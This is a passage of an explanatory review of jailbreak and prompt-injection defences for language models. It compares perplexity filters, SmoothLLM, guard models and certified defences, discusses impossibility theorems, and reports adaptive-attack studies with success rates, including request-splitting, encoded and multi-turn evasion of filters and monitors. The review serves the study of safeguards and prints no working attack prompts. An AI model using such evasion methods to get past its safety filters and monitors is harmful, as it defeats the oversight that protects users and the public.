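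The results for GPT-3.5 seem to contradict the general pattern, because SmoothLLM cut PAIR's success rate from 51% to 10%. But the perplexity filter also cut it, to 17%, which is suspicious because the filter hardly affected PAIR's prompts for Vicuna. *JailbreakBench* reported the same oddity. PAIR's success rate on GPT-3.5 fell from 71% to 17% with the perplexity filter and to 18% with a defence that deletes words missing from an English dictionary. On Vicuna, deleting such words only cut the rate from 69% to 61%.

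PAIR's prompts for GPT-3.5 may have been less fluent than those for Vicuna. Or many of them may have failed when the researchers resent them to GPT-3.5, which would make any defence look effective. OpenAI may have changed the model in the meantime. *JailbreakBench* reports that GCG's success rate on GPT models fell to about 5% after the release of its collection of jailbreaks, probably because of safety patches. Resending the old prompts without a defence would show how much of the drop the defences caused. In Lin and colleagues' later test on GPT-3.5, PAIR's success rate fell less, from 56% to 42% with the filter and to 34% with SmoothLLM.

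### Fluent attacks that rewording can break

Stronger counterevidence comes from defences that change words instead of characters. One defence in *JailbreakBench* replaces about 5% of words with synonyms. It cut PAIR's success rate on Vicuna from 69% to 22%, far more than SmoothLLM did. If PAIR's prompts worked only through their meaning, replacing so few words with synonyms should have made little difference.

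PAIR stops at the first wording that works, so some of its prompts may only just work, and almost any change would make them fail. This can't be the whole explanation, because the same defence cut the success rate of a popular handwritten jailbreak from 90% to 17%. Some automatically chosen synonyms may also have garbled the request. Lin and colleagues likewise found that changing characters worked better against GCG, and changing words against PAIR. Fluent attacks therefore seem to depend partly on the choice of words, which is consistent with the evidence that refusals do too.

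Paraphrasing can also weaken a fluent attack. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreaking Large Language Models Through Alignment Vulnerabilities in Out-of-Distribution Settings*, tested an attack in which GPT-4 writes prompts in unusually obscure language. When GPT-3.5 paraphrased the prompts, the attack's success rate against Llama 2 70B fell from 75% to 24% on AdvBench requests. The researchers attribute most of this drop to the paraphrases being easier to understand, since the attack depended on obscurity. The original prompts also had a higher average perplexity than ordinary questions, so they were less typical of fluent attacks than PAIR's prompts.

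The benefit depended on the target model. With the same paraphraser, the success rate stayed at about 30% on GPT-4 and rose from 22% to 27% on Llama 3 70B. The attack had already worked less often on these models, and its successes on them apparently depended less on obscure wording. The judge in this experiment only searched for refusal phrases, but agreed with human labels on at least 95% of the answers in each of four samples.

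Semantic smoothing combines paraphrasing with SmoothLLM's vote. It rewrites several copies of a prompt, for example by paraphrasing, summarising or translating them, and counts how many get a refusal. Lin and colleagues tested two versions of semantic smoothing on Vicuna and compared them with their own method, which makes random changes to a prompt and then rewrites it. The table gives success rates on requests from AdvBench. AutoDAN-Turbo is a newer automated attack that combines different strategies in fluent prompts.

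| Defence | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 98% | 80% |
| Perplexity filter | 0% | 96% | 80% |
| SmoothLLM | 9% | 52% | 52% |
| Semantic smoothing, random choice of rewriting | 7% | 42% | 56% |
| Semantic smoothing, trained choice of rewriting | 2% | 22% | 44% |
| Lin and colleagues' method, trained choice | 0% | 20% | 38% |

The best of these defences prevented about four-fifths of PAIR's successes but only about half of AutoDAN-Turbo's. The trained versions use a small network to choose a suitable rewriting for each prompt. The network learns partly from examples of jailbreaks, so these versions may do worse on unfamiliar attacks. They damaged ordinary answers much less than SmoothLLM did. Vicuna's accuracy on the instruction-following test was 38.1% without a defence, 36.7% with Lin and colleagues' method and 19.8% with SmoothLLM.

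Lin and colleagues found a smaller difference between suffixes and fluent prompts under SmoothLLM on Qwen2.5, the newest of their four targets. The defence reduced GCG's success rate from 19% to 12% and PAIR's from 32% to 24%. The perplexity filter still blocked all of the successful GCG attacks and none of the successful PAIR attacks, so its weakness against fluent prompts is not limited to older targets.

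### Fluent prompts on newer models

Pratap and colleagues tested similar defences on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters, including Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6. They used 100 fluent jailbreak prompts, mostly from public sources such as Reddit and GitHub. The perplexity filter flagged none of the 3,000 records, but these are the same 100 prompts counted for six models and five thresholds, so the evidence is smaller than it looks. The result still agrees with the earlier tests.

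The prompts succeeded 13.3% of the time on average without a defence, 15.2% with SmoothLLM and 16.0% with semantic smoothing. The rates differed greatly between models. Without a defence, four of the six refused all 100 prompts, while Phi-4 complied with 24 and Granite 4.1 with 56. Pratap and colleagues conclude that, for single prompts, the choice of model matters more than the choice of defence.

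They also argue that a defence can make a model less safe. SmoothLLM raised the attack success rate on Phi-4 from 24% to 38%, perhaps because misspelt requests looked less like those the model had learned to refuse. Semantic smoothing raised it from the same 24% to 32%, and they suggest that a paraphrase sometimes puts a request into words the model hasn't learned to refuse. Both explanations are plausible, given how much small changes of wording affected refusals in other experiments.

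However, the evidence for harm is weak. The rise under SmoothLLM had a p-value of about 0.03, and the researchers didn't correct for making 30 comparisons between models and defences. Phi-4's rate was also only 11% with the perplexity filter, even though the filter had flagged nothing. A second check in the filter, based on token counts, may have stopped some prompts. If it didn't, the difference of 13 percentage points came from variation between runs, which could also explain the 14-point rise under SmoothLLM.

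Pratap and colleagues found that defences which worked well against suffixes added little or nothing against a varied set of fluent prompts. They did not try suffixes on these models, so their study can't show whether the gap between GCG and PAIR has changed. The fluent prompts came from people and earlier research, and an attacking model that wrote new ones for each target might have produced different results.

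### Filters that judge the request

Fluent attacks don't have the same advantage over every defence. Erase-and-Check, another defence from 2023, deletes parts of a prompt and has a safety classifier examine what remains. Its designers meant it to expose a harmful request by removing the suffix, but the classifier can also recognise one in fluent text. It was more effective against the fluent attack in *JailbreakBench*, where, with Llama Guard as the classifier, it cut PAIR's success rate on Vicuna from 69% to 0% and GCG's from 80% to 17%.

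The results for Erase-and-Check vary between studies. Lin and colleagues also found that it stopped nearly all of PAIR's attacks on Vicuna, but AutoDAN-Turbo still succeeded on 37% of requests, and accuracy on ordinary instructions fell by half. Pratap and colleagues found that it left the average success rate of attacks almost unchanged.

*SoK* (2025) compared safeguards on Llama 3 8B, including several guard models and the perplexity filter. The table gives the share of attack prompts that each of these let through when it checked only the prompt. AutoDAN, an older method than AutoDAN-Turbo, uses an automated search as GCG does, but produces readable prose. TAP has a language model write the prompts.

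| Defence | GCG | AutoDAN | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | 62% | 100% | 100% |
| Prompt Guard | 8% | 42% | 94% |
| Llama Guard | 39% | 48% | 46% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 2% | 6% |
| GuardReasoner | 0% | 1% | 7% |

The filter let through every AutoDAN prompt even though a search had produced them, so fluency protects an attack from this filter whether or not a language model wrote it. The filter also missed most of the GCG suffixes, a much worse result than Jain and colleagues reported. Both studies set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any plain request in a list, so a single unusual request could make the filter too lenient.

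Prompt Guard, a small classifier from Meta, caught most suffixes but almost none of TAP's prompts. WildGuard and GuardReasoner, which use larger language models to judge whether a request is harmful, caught more than 90% of both. TAP also had an advantage in this comparison because it could revise its prompts in response to the defence, while the GCG suffixes were fixed. GuardReasoner, which reasons step by step before giving a verdict, was among the slowest defences tested.

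Even these guard models did badly when an attack spread a request over several messages. In *SoK*, GuardReasoner let through 74% of one set of multi-turn attacks and 96% of another. Pratap and colleagues found that the four models that had refused every single prompt gave in to between 5% and 76% of multi-turn attacks. A monitor that examined the whole conversation after each message flagged only 12% of the successful attacks and 15% of the conversations without a jailbreak. The monitor's designers had reported a 93% success rate on their own benchmark, but Pratap and colleagues had to supply part of its decision rule, and the individual messages in their attacks looked more innocent.

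## What theory says about filtering by meaning

Guard models that judge what a request asks for can stop many fluent attacks that pass a perplexity filter. Several researchers have argued that no such safeguard can catch every rewording. The simplest argument is a count. Suppose a sentence has ten places, and at each one a writer can choose among four interchangeable words. The number of possible wordings is

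4^10 = 1,048,576.

A list of 1,000 known wordings covers less than 0.1% of these. With twenty such places, there are about 1.1 trillion wordings. Some combinations would be awkward, but changes in word order would add many more wordings.

There are too many possible wordings for a list of known attacks to work, but a classifier can recognise wordings it has never seen. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) calls a guard model that reads answers semantically robust if it gives an answer and all its paraphrases the same safety label. If a classifier of requests missed only one wording in 10,000, it would still miss about 105 of the million or so wordings, and an attacker needs just one. Finding one by trying wordings at random would take about 10,000 attempts on average, so the protection depends largely on whether attackers have a faster way to find the missed wordings.

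### Guarantees for added and altered text

Some defences come with a certificate, a proof that they will stop every attack of a specified kind. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) give one for Erase-and-Check in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*. To defend against suffixes, Erase-and-Check deletes the last token of a prompt, then the last two, and so on up to a limit d. A safety classifier checks the full prompt and every shortened version, and the defence blocks the prompt if the classifier flags any of them. If an attacker appends at most d tokens to a request that the classifier recognises as harmful, one of the checked versions is the original request, so the defence blocks the prompt whatever the suffix.

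The certified detection rate is therefore the classifier's detection rate on plain requests, and researchers can measure it without running any attacks. Kumar and colleagues report 92% with Llama 2 as the classifier and 100% with a small classifier they trained for the task. The 100% is less impressive because the training and test requests both came from AdvBench, which contains near-duplicates. With d set to 20, the Llama 2 version labelled 97% of harmless prompts correctly.

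The guarantee requires many more checks if the attacker can add text anywhere in the prompt. A suffix of up to d tokens requires only d + 1 checks. For a single block inserted anywhere in a prompt of n tokens, the number of checks grows in proportion to n × d, and for tokens scattered individually it grows as n^d. A 100-token prompt with 20 scattered additions would need more than 10^20 checks.

The certificate cannot cover paraphrases, however much the defence checks, because a paraphrase replaces the original words instead of adding to them. For example, deleting words from "What happens in the last scene?" cannot produce "How does the film end?" The defence then works only if the classifier recognises the new wording by itself. The certificate could in principle cover a model-written attack that surrounds the exact request with a story, but a paragraph of story is much longer than 20 tokens.

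SmoothLLM, which did much better in tests against suffixes than against fluent prompts, has a different kind of guarantee. Robey and colleagues assume that a suffix is "k-unstable", meaning that the attack fails whenever at least k of the suffix's characters change. They then calculate the chance that enough random changes land in the suffix to break the attack, and from that the chance that the vote produces a safe answer.

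Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, argue that this assumption rarely holds. In their tests on Llama 2 and Vicuna, the attack success rate declined gradually as more characters changed, instead of dropping to zero. They propose a weaker assumption, that once at least k characters have changed, the attack succeeds with probability at most ε. For GCG on Llama 2, they fitted the curve

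success rate ≈ 0.292 × e^(−0.376k) + 0.013,

which is below 5% from k = 6 onwards. In their worked example, a 240-character prompt ends in a 100-character suffix, and SmoothLLM changes 24 characters. Under the weaker assumption, each altered copy has at least about a 93% chance of getting a safe answer, and a vote among ten copies raises this above 99.9%.

The new guarantee is only as reliable as its measurements, which come from known attacks on two small models. The fitted curve never falls below 1.3%, so no number of changes would justify a smaller ε. Kumarappan and Mehrotra add that PAIR's prompts would need a higher k than GCG's, and they leave changes of meaning to future work. In their example, SmoothLLM gives no guarantee against a prompt that still works after all 24 changes, and a fluent prompt may do so.

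### Text that safety training did not reach

Safeguards can stop a paraphrase only if a classifier or the model itself recognises the request. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, attribute the model's failures partly to mismatched generalisation, the gap between its abilities and its safety training. The model can follow instructions in many languages, formats and styles that the safety examples don't include, and its training to refuse may not carry over to them.

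Wei and colleagues describe a second cause, competing objectives. Developers train a model both to follow instructions and to refuse harmful ones, and a prompt can bring these aims into conflict. The two causes can operate together. The rewritten prompts in the Adversarial Humanities Benchmark, for instance, combined an unusual style with a new task for the model.

Wei and colleagues used these two ideas to design attacks on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3. The attacks succeeded on more than 96% of the requests tested, including all 32 from the developers' own red-teaming, where any on-topic answer counted as a success, accurate or not. Because the attacks worked, the two ideas are probably at least partly right, but they may not explain every jailbreak. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the reasons for these failures "insufficiently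 understood" and treats the two causes as a prominent hypothesis.

If the hypothesis is right, making models larger will not solve the problem and may make it worse, because a more capable model understands more kinds of text that its safety training did not cover. Wei and colleagues conclude that safeguards should be as sophisticated as the model they protect, a principle they call safety-capability parity.

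This argument applies to how developers train models now and doesn't prove that the gap must remain. Andriushchenko and Flammarion needed only a few hundred examples to teach a model to refuse unfamiliar past-tense requests, though the model also refused more harmless requests. A developer therefore needs to train on enough kinds of wording, not on a million wordings of each request. How many kinds are enough is an open question.

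### Coded answers and divided requests

Other researchers have tried to prove that some gap will always remain. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) consider an external filter that permits or blocks text according to its meaning. They begin with Rice's theorem, which states that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. A filter that could always tell whether a program is malicious would be such a procedure, so it can't exist. They acknowledge that the theorem concerns idealised computers with unlimited memory and doesn't strictly apply to real ones, but they point to the long struggle to detect computer viruses as evidence that the problem is hard in practice too.

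Their next argument works for texts of limited length. It has four assumptions:

- The model can put its answer into any reversible code that the user describes.
- The user may know how to decode the answer.
- The filter sees only the answer and doesn't know the code.
- A coded version of a forbidden text is also forbidden if the user can decode it.

Suppose the cinema's assistant replies, "The café opens at ten." In some code, this sentence means "The butler did it." The filter can't rule out that the visitor is using that code, so it must block the reply. The same is true of every other sentence, so the filter must block either everything or nothing.

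The conclusion follows from the assumptions, but those assumptions describe something different from a paraphrase attack. A reworded question normally gets an answer in plain language, which a filter can read as easily as the user can. Real users also don't know in advance which answers a filter permits, as Glukhov and colleagues point out, so they would need a code that works on any text. Simple codes of that sort usually produce visible gibberish, which a filter could block without decoding.

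The third argument in *LLM Censorship* is more relevant to ordinary language. A user can divide a forbidden request into harmless parts, ask for each in a separate conversation, and combine the answers. A cinema visitor might ask which characters appear in the sequel and, in another conversation, which actors have left the series. Neither answer alone reveals the ending, but together they suggest who dies. The attack works only if the filter permits each part and judges each conversation separately, and the user knows how the parts fit together.

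That last condition can be hard to meet. Anyone could assemble a secret document from the letters of the alphabet, but only if they already knew what it said. Glukhov and colleagues therefore say that the practical risk needs assessing case by case. A provider could avoid the risk by approving every possible prompt and answer in advance, along with their combinations, but the model would then be little more than a large lookup table.

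### Behaviour that training makes rare

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, study the trained model instead of a filter. They treat the model's output as a mixture of two components,

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊,

where P₋ behaves badly, P₊ behaves well, and α is the weight of the bad component before the model has read a prompt. Safety training can make α very small. But a prompt changes the weights, because the model continues a text in the way that best fits what it has read so far. If the prompt is more typical of P₋ than of P₊, the weight of P₋ rises.

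The proof assumes that the components are distinguishable. On average, each sentence typical of P₋ must favour it by at least β, measured as the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two components give the sentence. After n such sentences, the odds in favour of P₋ have grown by a factor of roughly e^(βn). This growth eventually overcomes any α above zero. The number of sentences that suffices is

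n = (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4) / β,

where ε is the remaining gap between the model's average behaviour and the bad level that defines P₋.

Because of the logarithm, making a behaviour rarer gives only weak protection. If β is 5 and ε is 0.1, four sentences are enough when α is one in a million, and seven are enough when it is one in a trillion. The theorem would not apply if training removed the behaviour completely, because α would then be zero.

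Wolf and colleagues tested the theory on a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. They could not extract a bad component from the model, so they trained a copy to behave badly and used that instead. The original model's behaviour shifted after about three sentences, close to the prediction. However, the behaviour they tested was agreeableness, a personality trait, and such an experiment doesn't show that a model would give accurate help with a dangerous task.

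They also prove that an attacker needs more text in a conversation than in a single prompt, because the model's well-behaved replies shift the weights back towards P₊. Limiting prompt length could therefore protect a model in theory. But training that makes bad behaviour rarer may also make it easier to distinguish, which would raise β and shorten the prompt needed. Wolf and colleagues found preliminary signs of this but leave it as a conjecture.

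The theorem doesn't cover guard models. The prompts in the proof consist of text typical of the bad component, which a guard model might flag easily. In *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) try to extend the argument to training and filters together. They argue that if training only changes the probabilities of answers, every answer that was possible before remains possible, and a filter with limited computation may not catch all the harmful ones. In their tests on several models, the rate of harmful answers fell as they gave the filters more computation, then levelled off above zero. But they identified harmful answers mainly by keywords, and a method that sometimes flags harmless answers would produce the same plateau even if no harmful answers remained.

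### Filters weaker than the model

The strongest result about guard models comes from cryptography. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, consider a prompt filter that runs much faster than the model and has no access to the model's weights. The filter must also accept varied innocent prompts, since otherwise it could block everything. They assume that time-lock puzzles exist. These are problems that are quick to create but take a long series of calculations to solve, and using more computers at once doesn't help. Cryptographers have proposed several, each based on a calculation that they believe has no shortcut.

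Such a puzzle can hide a harmful request inside a prompt that looks innocent. A model that runs long enough can solve the puzzle and act on the request. A filter that must decide sooner can't tell the prompt from an ordinary one, so it must accept both or block both. Ball and colleagues conclude that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a model that can be sent harmful prompts that no much faster filter can tell from the innocent ones. Blocking more borderline requests wouldn't avoid this result, as long as the filter still accepted a varied set of prompts.

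The theorem guarantees only that some such model exists. The model in the proof looks for hidden puzzles and solves them, and Ball and colleagues admit that its behaviour may be contrived. The title of Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) is stronger than the theorem, because nobody has proved that every model has this weakness.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues have two answers to this objection. In *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), a later version of the paper, they argue that an outside body without access to a model's internals would need a filter that works for every model, so one counterexample is enough. They had also pointed out in 2025 that apparently artificial flaws have led to real losses, including the theft of more than $60 million from programs on the Ethereum blockchain in 2016. Some practical evidence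 comes from Jaiden Fairoze and colleagues, who, Quanta Magazine reports, got disguised requests past the filters of several commercial chatbots because the models could decode them and the filters could not. But the disguise was far simpler than the one in the proof, and a better filter could learn to recognise it.

Ball and colleagues also consider filters that rewrite prompts, as the paraphrasing defences do. Their proof relies on hidden signals that survive the filter's edits. They note that nobody can yet make signals that survive every edit, so a thorough paraphrase might still work.

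Another of their theorems covers filters that read both the prompt and the answer, and it holds even if the filter has more computing time than the model. It assumes that harm is hard to recognise from the text and may emerge only when somebody uses the answer. Their example is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain clients. They acknowledge that a filter is easy to build where harmful answers are easy to recognise. The cinema's filter has this easier task if the assistant simply names the murderer.

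From these results, Ball and colleagues conclude that developers must invest at least as much in safety as in capability. The theorems support only the narrower claim that a filter with far less computation than the model can't be reliable for every possible model. They don't show that equal investment would be enough, or how weak a filter can be before real attackers can exploit the difference. If the filter were as powerful as the model, the developer would also have to make sure the filter was safe.

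### What the theorems leave open

All three groups leave out safeguards that use or control the model's internal computation, such as the classifiers in GPT-5.6 that read activations. Such safeguards may still miss some attacks, and Glukhov and colleagues expect guarantees for them to be hard to establish. Two other replies are that a filter can read the prompt and the answer together, and that a provider can monitor accounts over time. The table shows how far each reply is valid.

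| Limit | Reading prompt and answer together | Monitoring accounts over time |
|---|---|---|
| Coded answers (Glukhov and colleagues) | Survives if the prompt reveals the code | Survives if the monitor also sees the prompts |
| Divided requests (Glukhov and colleagues) | Fails, because each exchange is harmless | Survives if the parts come from one account |
| Rare behaviour (Wolf and colleagues) | Survives, because the theorem covers only the trained model | Survives for the same reason |
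| Hidden requests (Ball and colleagues) | Survives if the answer is plainly harmful | Survives if a later check can take longer than the model |
| Answers with hidden harm (Ball and colleagues) | Fails, because the theorem covers such filters | Survives only once the harm becomes visible |

Account monitoring survives most often because it can use evidence and time that a filter lacks. A filter has to be quick because it delays every answer. A provider can spend hours examining a suspicious account, although by then the user already has the answers. Someone who splits a request across several accounts or several companies' models would be harder to detect.

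A further reply is that a worst-case theorem doesn't show how hard it is to attack a real model. Wolf and colleagues calculate the length of a prompt that changes a model's general behaviour, but not how hard it is to get accurate help with a particular dangerous task. In Ball and colleagues' proof, the harmful prompts are easy to write, but they work only on a model that will solve the puzzle. The theorems therefore don't refute this reply, but a model is protected in this way only if attacking it really is hard.

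Robey and colleagues argue that the attacker has to do most of the computation, since SmoothLLM typically uses no more than 20 queries to defend against a suffix that GCG found through a long search. This advantage largely disappears against fluent attacks such as PAIR, which need far fewer queries than GCG. A provider using SmoothLLM with ten copies would have to generate ten answers to every prompt, including those from honest users.

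The effort an attack takes also depends on how many answers the attacker needs. The theorems concern whether a harmful prompt can get through, but OpenAI's threat model for biology assumes that serious harm would take repeated help over many steps. Suppose a monitor has a 20% chance of flagging each of 20 harmful exchanges. If these chances are independent, the attacker completes all 20 without a flag only about 1% of the time. That rises to 80% if a disguise that gets past the monitor once always gets past it again.

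## Tests in which the attacker adapts to the defence

The theorems don't show how hard it is to find an attack that gets past a real safeguard. Researchers can measure this only by searching for such an attack, but many published tests are static, meaning they use a fixed set of attacks, often from a public list of old jailbreaks. In an adaptive test, the attacker changes its approach in response to the defence.

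### What a fixed list of attacks can't show

Suppose the cinema's developer collects 200 messages that got the assistant to reveal the film's ending, and trains the assistant until it refuses them all. The attack success rate on that list is now 0%, whether the assistant has learned to protect the ending or only to recognise those 200 messages. The developer won't know which until a visitor tries a new message.

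In most uses of machine learning, a program that has partly memorised its examples still does well on similar cases, but Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Attacker Moves Second* that real attacks will inevitably be unlike the examples. Tests that use only fixed attacks remain common. For example, *AlcaTRAz* (2026), which presents a defence that transforms prompts before the model reads them, reports results only for fixed attacks and claims no robustness against an attacker who knows the defence's rule.

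*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two meanings of "adaptive". A "defense-adaptive" attacker knows how the defence works, and an "iterative-adaptive" attacker learns by querying the system repeatedly. A test may include either or both.

Researchers had already faced this problem with image classifiers, which an attacker can fool by changing the pixels slightly. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) called for testing every proposed defence against an attack designed with full knowledge of it. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen recently published defences, even though the designers had attempted adaptive tests of their own. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen, and the researchers concluded that such testing could not be automated. Adaptive attacks can also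 contain errors. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* reports that one published attack changed pixels by up to 20 times the permitted amount, and that the defence kept some of its robustness when the attack stayed within the limit.

### Twelve defences tested again

Nasr and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, applied this standard to 12 defences for language models. Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero. The defences were of four types:

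- Extra instructions or markings in the prompt (Spotlighting, prompt sandwiching and RPO).
- Training on examples of attacks (Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign).
- Separate classifiers that look for attacks (Protect AI, Prompt Guard, PIGuard and Model Armor).
- Hidden checks that rely on something the attacker isn't supposed to know (Data Sentinel and MELON).

The researchers chose the methods they thought most likely to work against each defence. In their reinforcement learning attack, a language model wrote candidate attacks, was given the defended system's responses, and was trained further on the results. In their search attack, a language model repeatedly rewrote its more promising attempts. They also used gradient-based search on one defence and held a public contest for human attackers.

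Of the defences tested, only RPO and Circuit Breakers are meant to stop jailbreaks. RPO adds to the prompt a passage optimised to prevent harmful answers, while Circuit Breakers changes the model itself. On HarmBench, a standard list of harmful requests, reinforcement learning achieved success rates of 98% against RPO and 100% against Circuit Breakers. A classifier supplied part of the attacker's reward, so the attacker could have learned to fool the classifier, but the researchers checked the successful attacks by hand. This is strong evidence against the two defences, but it isn't direct evidence about guard models that look for jailbreaks, because the study tested all four of its classifiers on prompt injection.

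The other ten defences concern prompt injection. The attack on StruQ succeeded in every case tested. The attack on Data Sentinel was meant to make the model do the attacker's task instead of the user's, and the model did it with over 80% accuracy, about the same as without the defence. The researchers tested the remaining eight defences on 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and travel tasks for AI agents. Against MetaSecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 trained to resist injections, the reported attack success rate was 2% with AgentDojo's fixed attacks and 96% with the search attack.

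The table covers the other seven defences. The adaptive columns give the share of scenarios in which the search attack succeeded at least once within 800 queries. For Protect AI, the researchers left out scenarios in which the way it works made the attacker's goal impossible. The last column gives the share of AgentDojo's legitimate tasks that the agent completed.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive | Llama 3.3 70B, adaptive | Legitimate tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
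|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 99% | 75% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 100% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 94% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 61% | 39% |
| Prompt Guard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 99% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 82% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 95% | 58% |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, but the search attack succeeded in 75% of scenarios. A developer who tested an ineffective defence on this model using only the fixed attack would therefore have given it a perfect score.

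PIGuard was the most effective defence on Gemini and Llama, but Gemini completed only about half as many legitimate tasks with it as without it. Nasr and colleagues conclude that the defences based on prompting gave no protection. This fits the results for Gemini and Llama, but Spotlighting cut the attack success rate on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%, or by about 22 scenarios. The search's results vary considerably from run to run, which may explain part of that drop. The researchers expect that a larger budget would also produce a high success rate on GPT-5 Mini.

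The choice of defences also limits the conclusion. The study left out systems such as CaMeL, in which the agent settles its plan before reading any outside material, because most of the chosen injections could not have worked against them. Nasr and colleagues argue that such systems suit only some tasks and make an agent less useful. But the defences they showed to be weak were mostly ones that rely on a model to tell malicious text from ordinary text.

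Chawin Sitawarin, one of the study's main contributors, had helped to develop StruQ, and Sander Schulhoff had published the description of prompt sandwiching that the study cites. The study therefore does not look like an attack by rivals on other people's work.

### Human attackers and automated ones

The contest covered only prompt injection. More than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the agent's reasoning and actions as it processed their text, and between them they beat every challenge.

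The contest and the search attack had 29 scenarios in common. The search succeeded in 69% of them, and the participants together succeeded in all of them. This compares a large group of people with a single run of a program, and Nasr and colleagues think several independent runs would have improved the program's result considerably. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. The contest is therefore good evidence for having many people with different ideas test a defence, but weak evidence that a typical expert does better than a program.

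The 100% is also a share of scenarios, not of individual submissions, most of which failed. With prompt sandwiching on GPT-5 Mini, only 0.2% or 0.3% of submissions worked, depending on how long the model reasoned.

### Gradients and readable text

Nasr and colleagues say that gradient-based search, the method behind GCG, is still unreliable against language models, and they generally recommend methods that work directly on text. The gradient only roughly indicates the effect of changing a word. In image classification, by contrast, gradient methods that needed little computation broke defences far more reliably than people could.

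Their own experiments hardly test this recommendation, because they used gradients only against RPO, where the success rate was 96%, almost the same as for reinforcement learning. The recommendation rests mostly on other researchers' experience that such attacks are slow, expensive and hard to tune. He and colleagues give another reason, which applies to AI agents. These agents alternate between writing text and using tools, and the usual suffix search doesn't directly apply because nobody can calculate a gradient through a tool call. Suffix attacks are still improving, however. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents designed new suffix optimisers, the best of which succeeded on up to 80% of held-out requests against an open guard model, compared with less than 50% for existing ones.

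### Learning from failure or just trying again

An adaptive attacker usually gets many attempts, while a static one often gets only one, so the adaptive attacker's higher success rate may come mostly from the extra attempts. Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026) separated the effect of adaptation from that of extra attempts in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*. Their experiment also adds evidence on jailbreaks, the part of Nasr and colleagues' study with less evidence.

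The tests used 300 requests from HarmBench and two small open models. The static test sent one fixed prompt per request. In the adaptive test, an attacking language model had up to ten attempts, as in PAIR. The self-reminder in the table is a note telling the model to decline harmful requests. The layered defence combines this note with Spotlighting, then has the model reread its answer in a fresh context and withhold it if it seems harmful.

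| Defence | Qwen2.5 7B, static | Qwen2.5 7B, ten attempts | Llama 3.1 8B, static | Llama 3.1 8B, ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 74.3% | 21.7% | 47.7% |
| Self-reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% | 8.0% | 16.3% |
| Spotlighting | 20.3% | 56.7% | 7.0% | 31.3% |
| Layered | 9.7% | 45.0% | 4.0% | 11.7% |

On Llama, the static test showed no real difference between the self-reminder and Spotlighting, but Spotlighting failed about twice as often when the attacker could try again. The layered defence prevented 71% of successes on Qwen in the static test but only 39% in the adaptive one. On Llama the drop was smaller, from 82% to 75%. Bayoumi and colleagues explain that a model's ability to recognise harm limits how well it can check its own answers. The layered defence also raised the refusal rate for harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, from 9.6% to 19.6% on Qwen and from 8.0%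 to 25.6% on Llama.

They then repeated the attack on 100 of the requests to Qwen, hiding the target's replies and telling the attacker only that each attempt had failed. Without a defence, the attacker succeeded on 70 requests, compared with 72 when it could read the replies. Against the layered defence, it succeeded on 41, compared with 48. Static attacks on the same requests had succeeded on 33 without a defence and 11 against the layered defence, so most of the increase came from trying again rather than from reading the replies.

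In *Adaptive Adversaries*, an experiment on AI agents, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro attack one another and themselves in 21 scenarios, mostly prompt injections and attempts to extract secrets. In the first round, attacks succeeded 0% to 1% of the time, depending on the target. Within 15 rounds, they succeeded 7.9% of the time against Opus, 9.5% against GPT-5.4 and 16.8% against Gemini. In a separate test on three scenarios, attackers that could see their earlier attempts and the replies won 13 of 36 contests. Attackers that had just as many attempts but couldn't see the earlier ones or the replies won none of 36.

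The two controls removed different information. Bayoumi and colleagues' attacker was still told that it had failed, and could apparently still see its own earlier prompts, so it could try something new. The attacker without a history in Jain, Hartmann and Li's test started afresh every time and may have kept repeating itself. If so, an attacker gains more from seeing its earlier attempts than from reading the target's replies, and vaguer refusals would offer little protection. However, the targets and tasks also differed, and both controls were small.

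Attacks from an adaptive test become a static test when somebody saves them and reuses them on another system. Jain, Hartmann and Li replayed 62 successful sequences of attacks, which worked again in 67% of trials on the original target but in only 12% on the other two models. Bayoumi and colleagues found that 7% of the attacks that had beaten a defended Qwen worked when replayed once on Llama with the same defence. A developer who tests a model with a downloaded collection of such attacks could therefore conclude that it is safe when a fresh search would quickly find attacks that work.

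### What an attack costs

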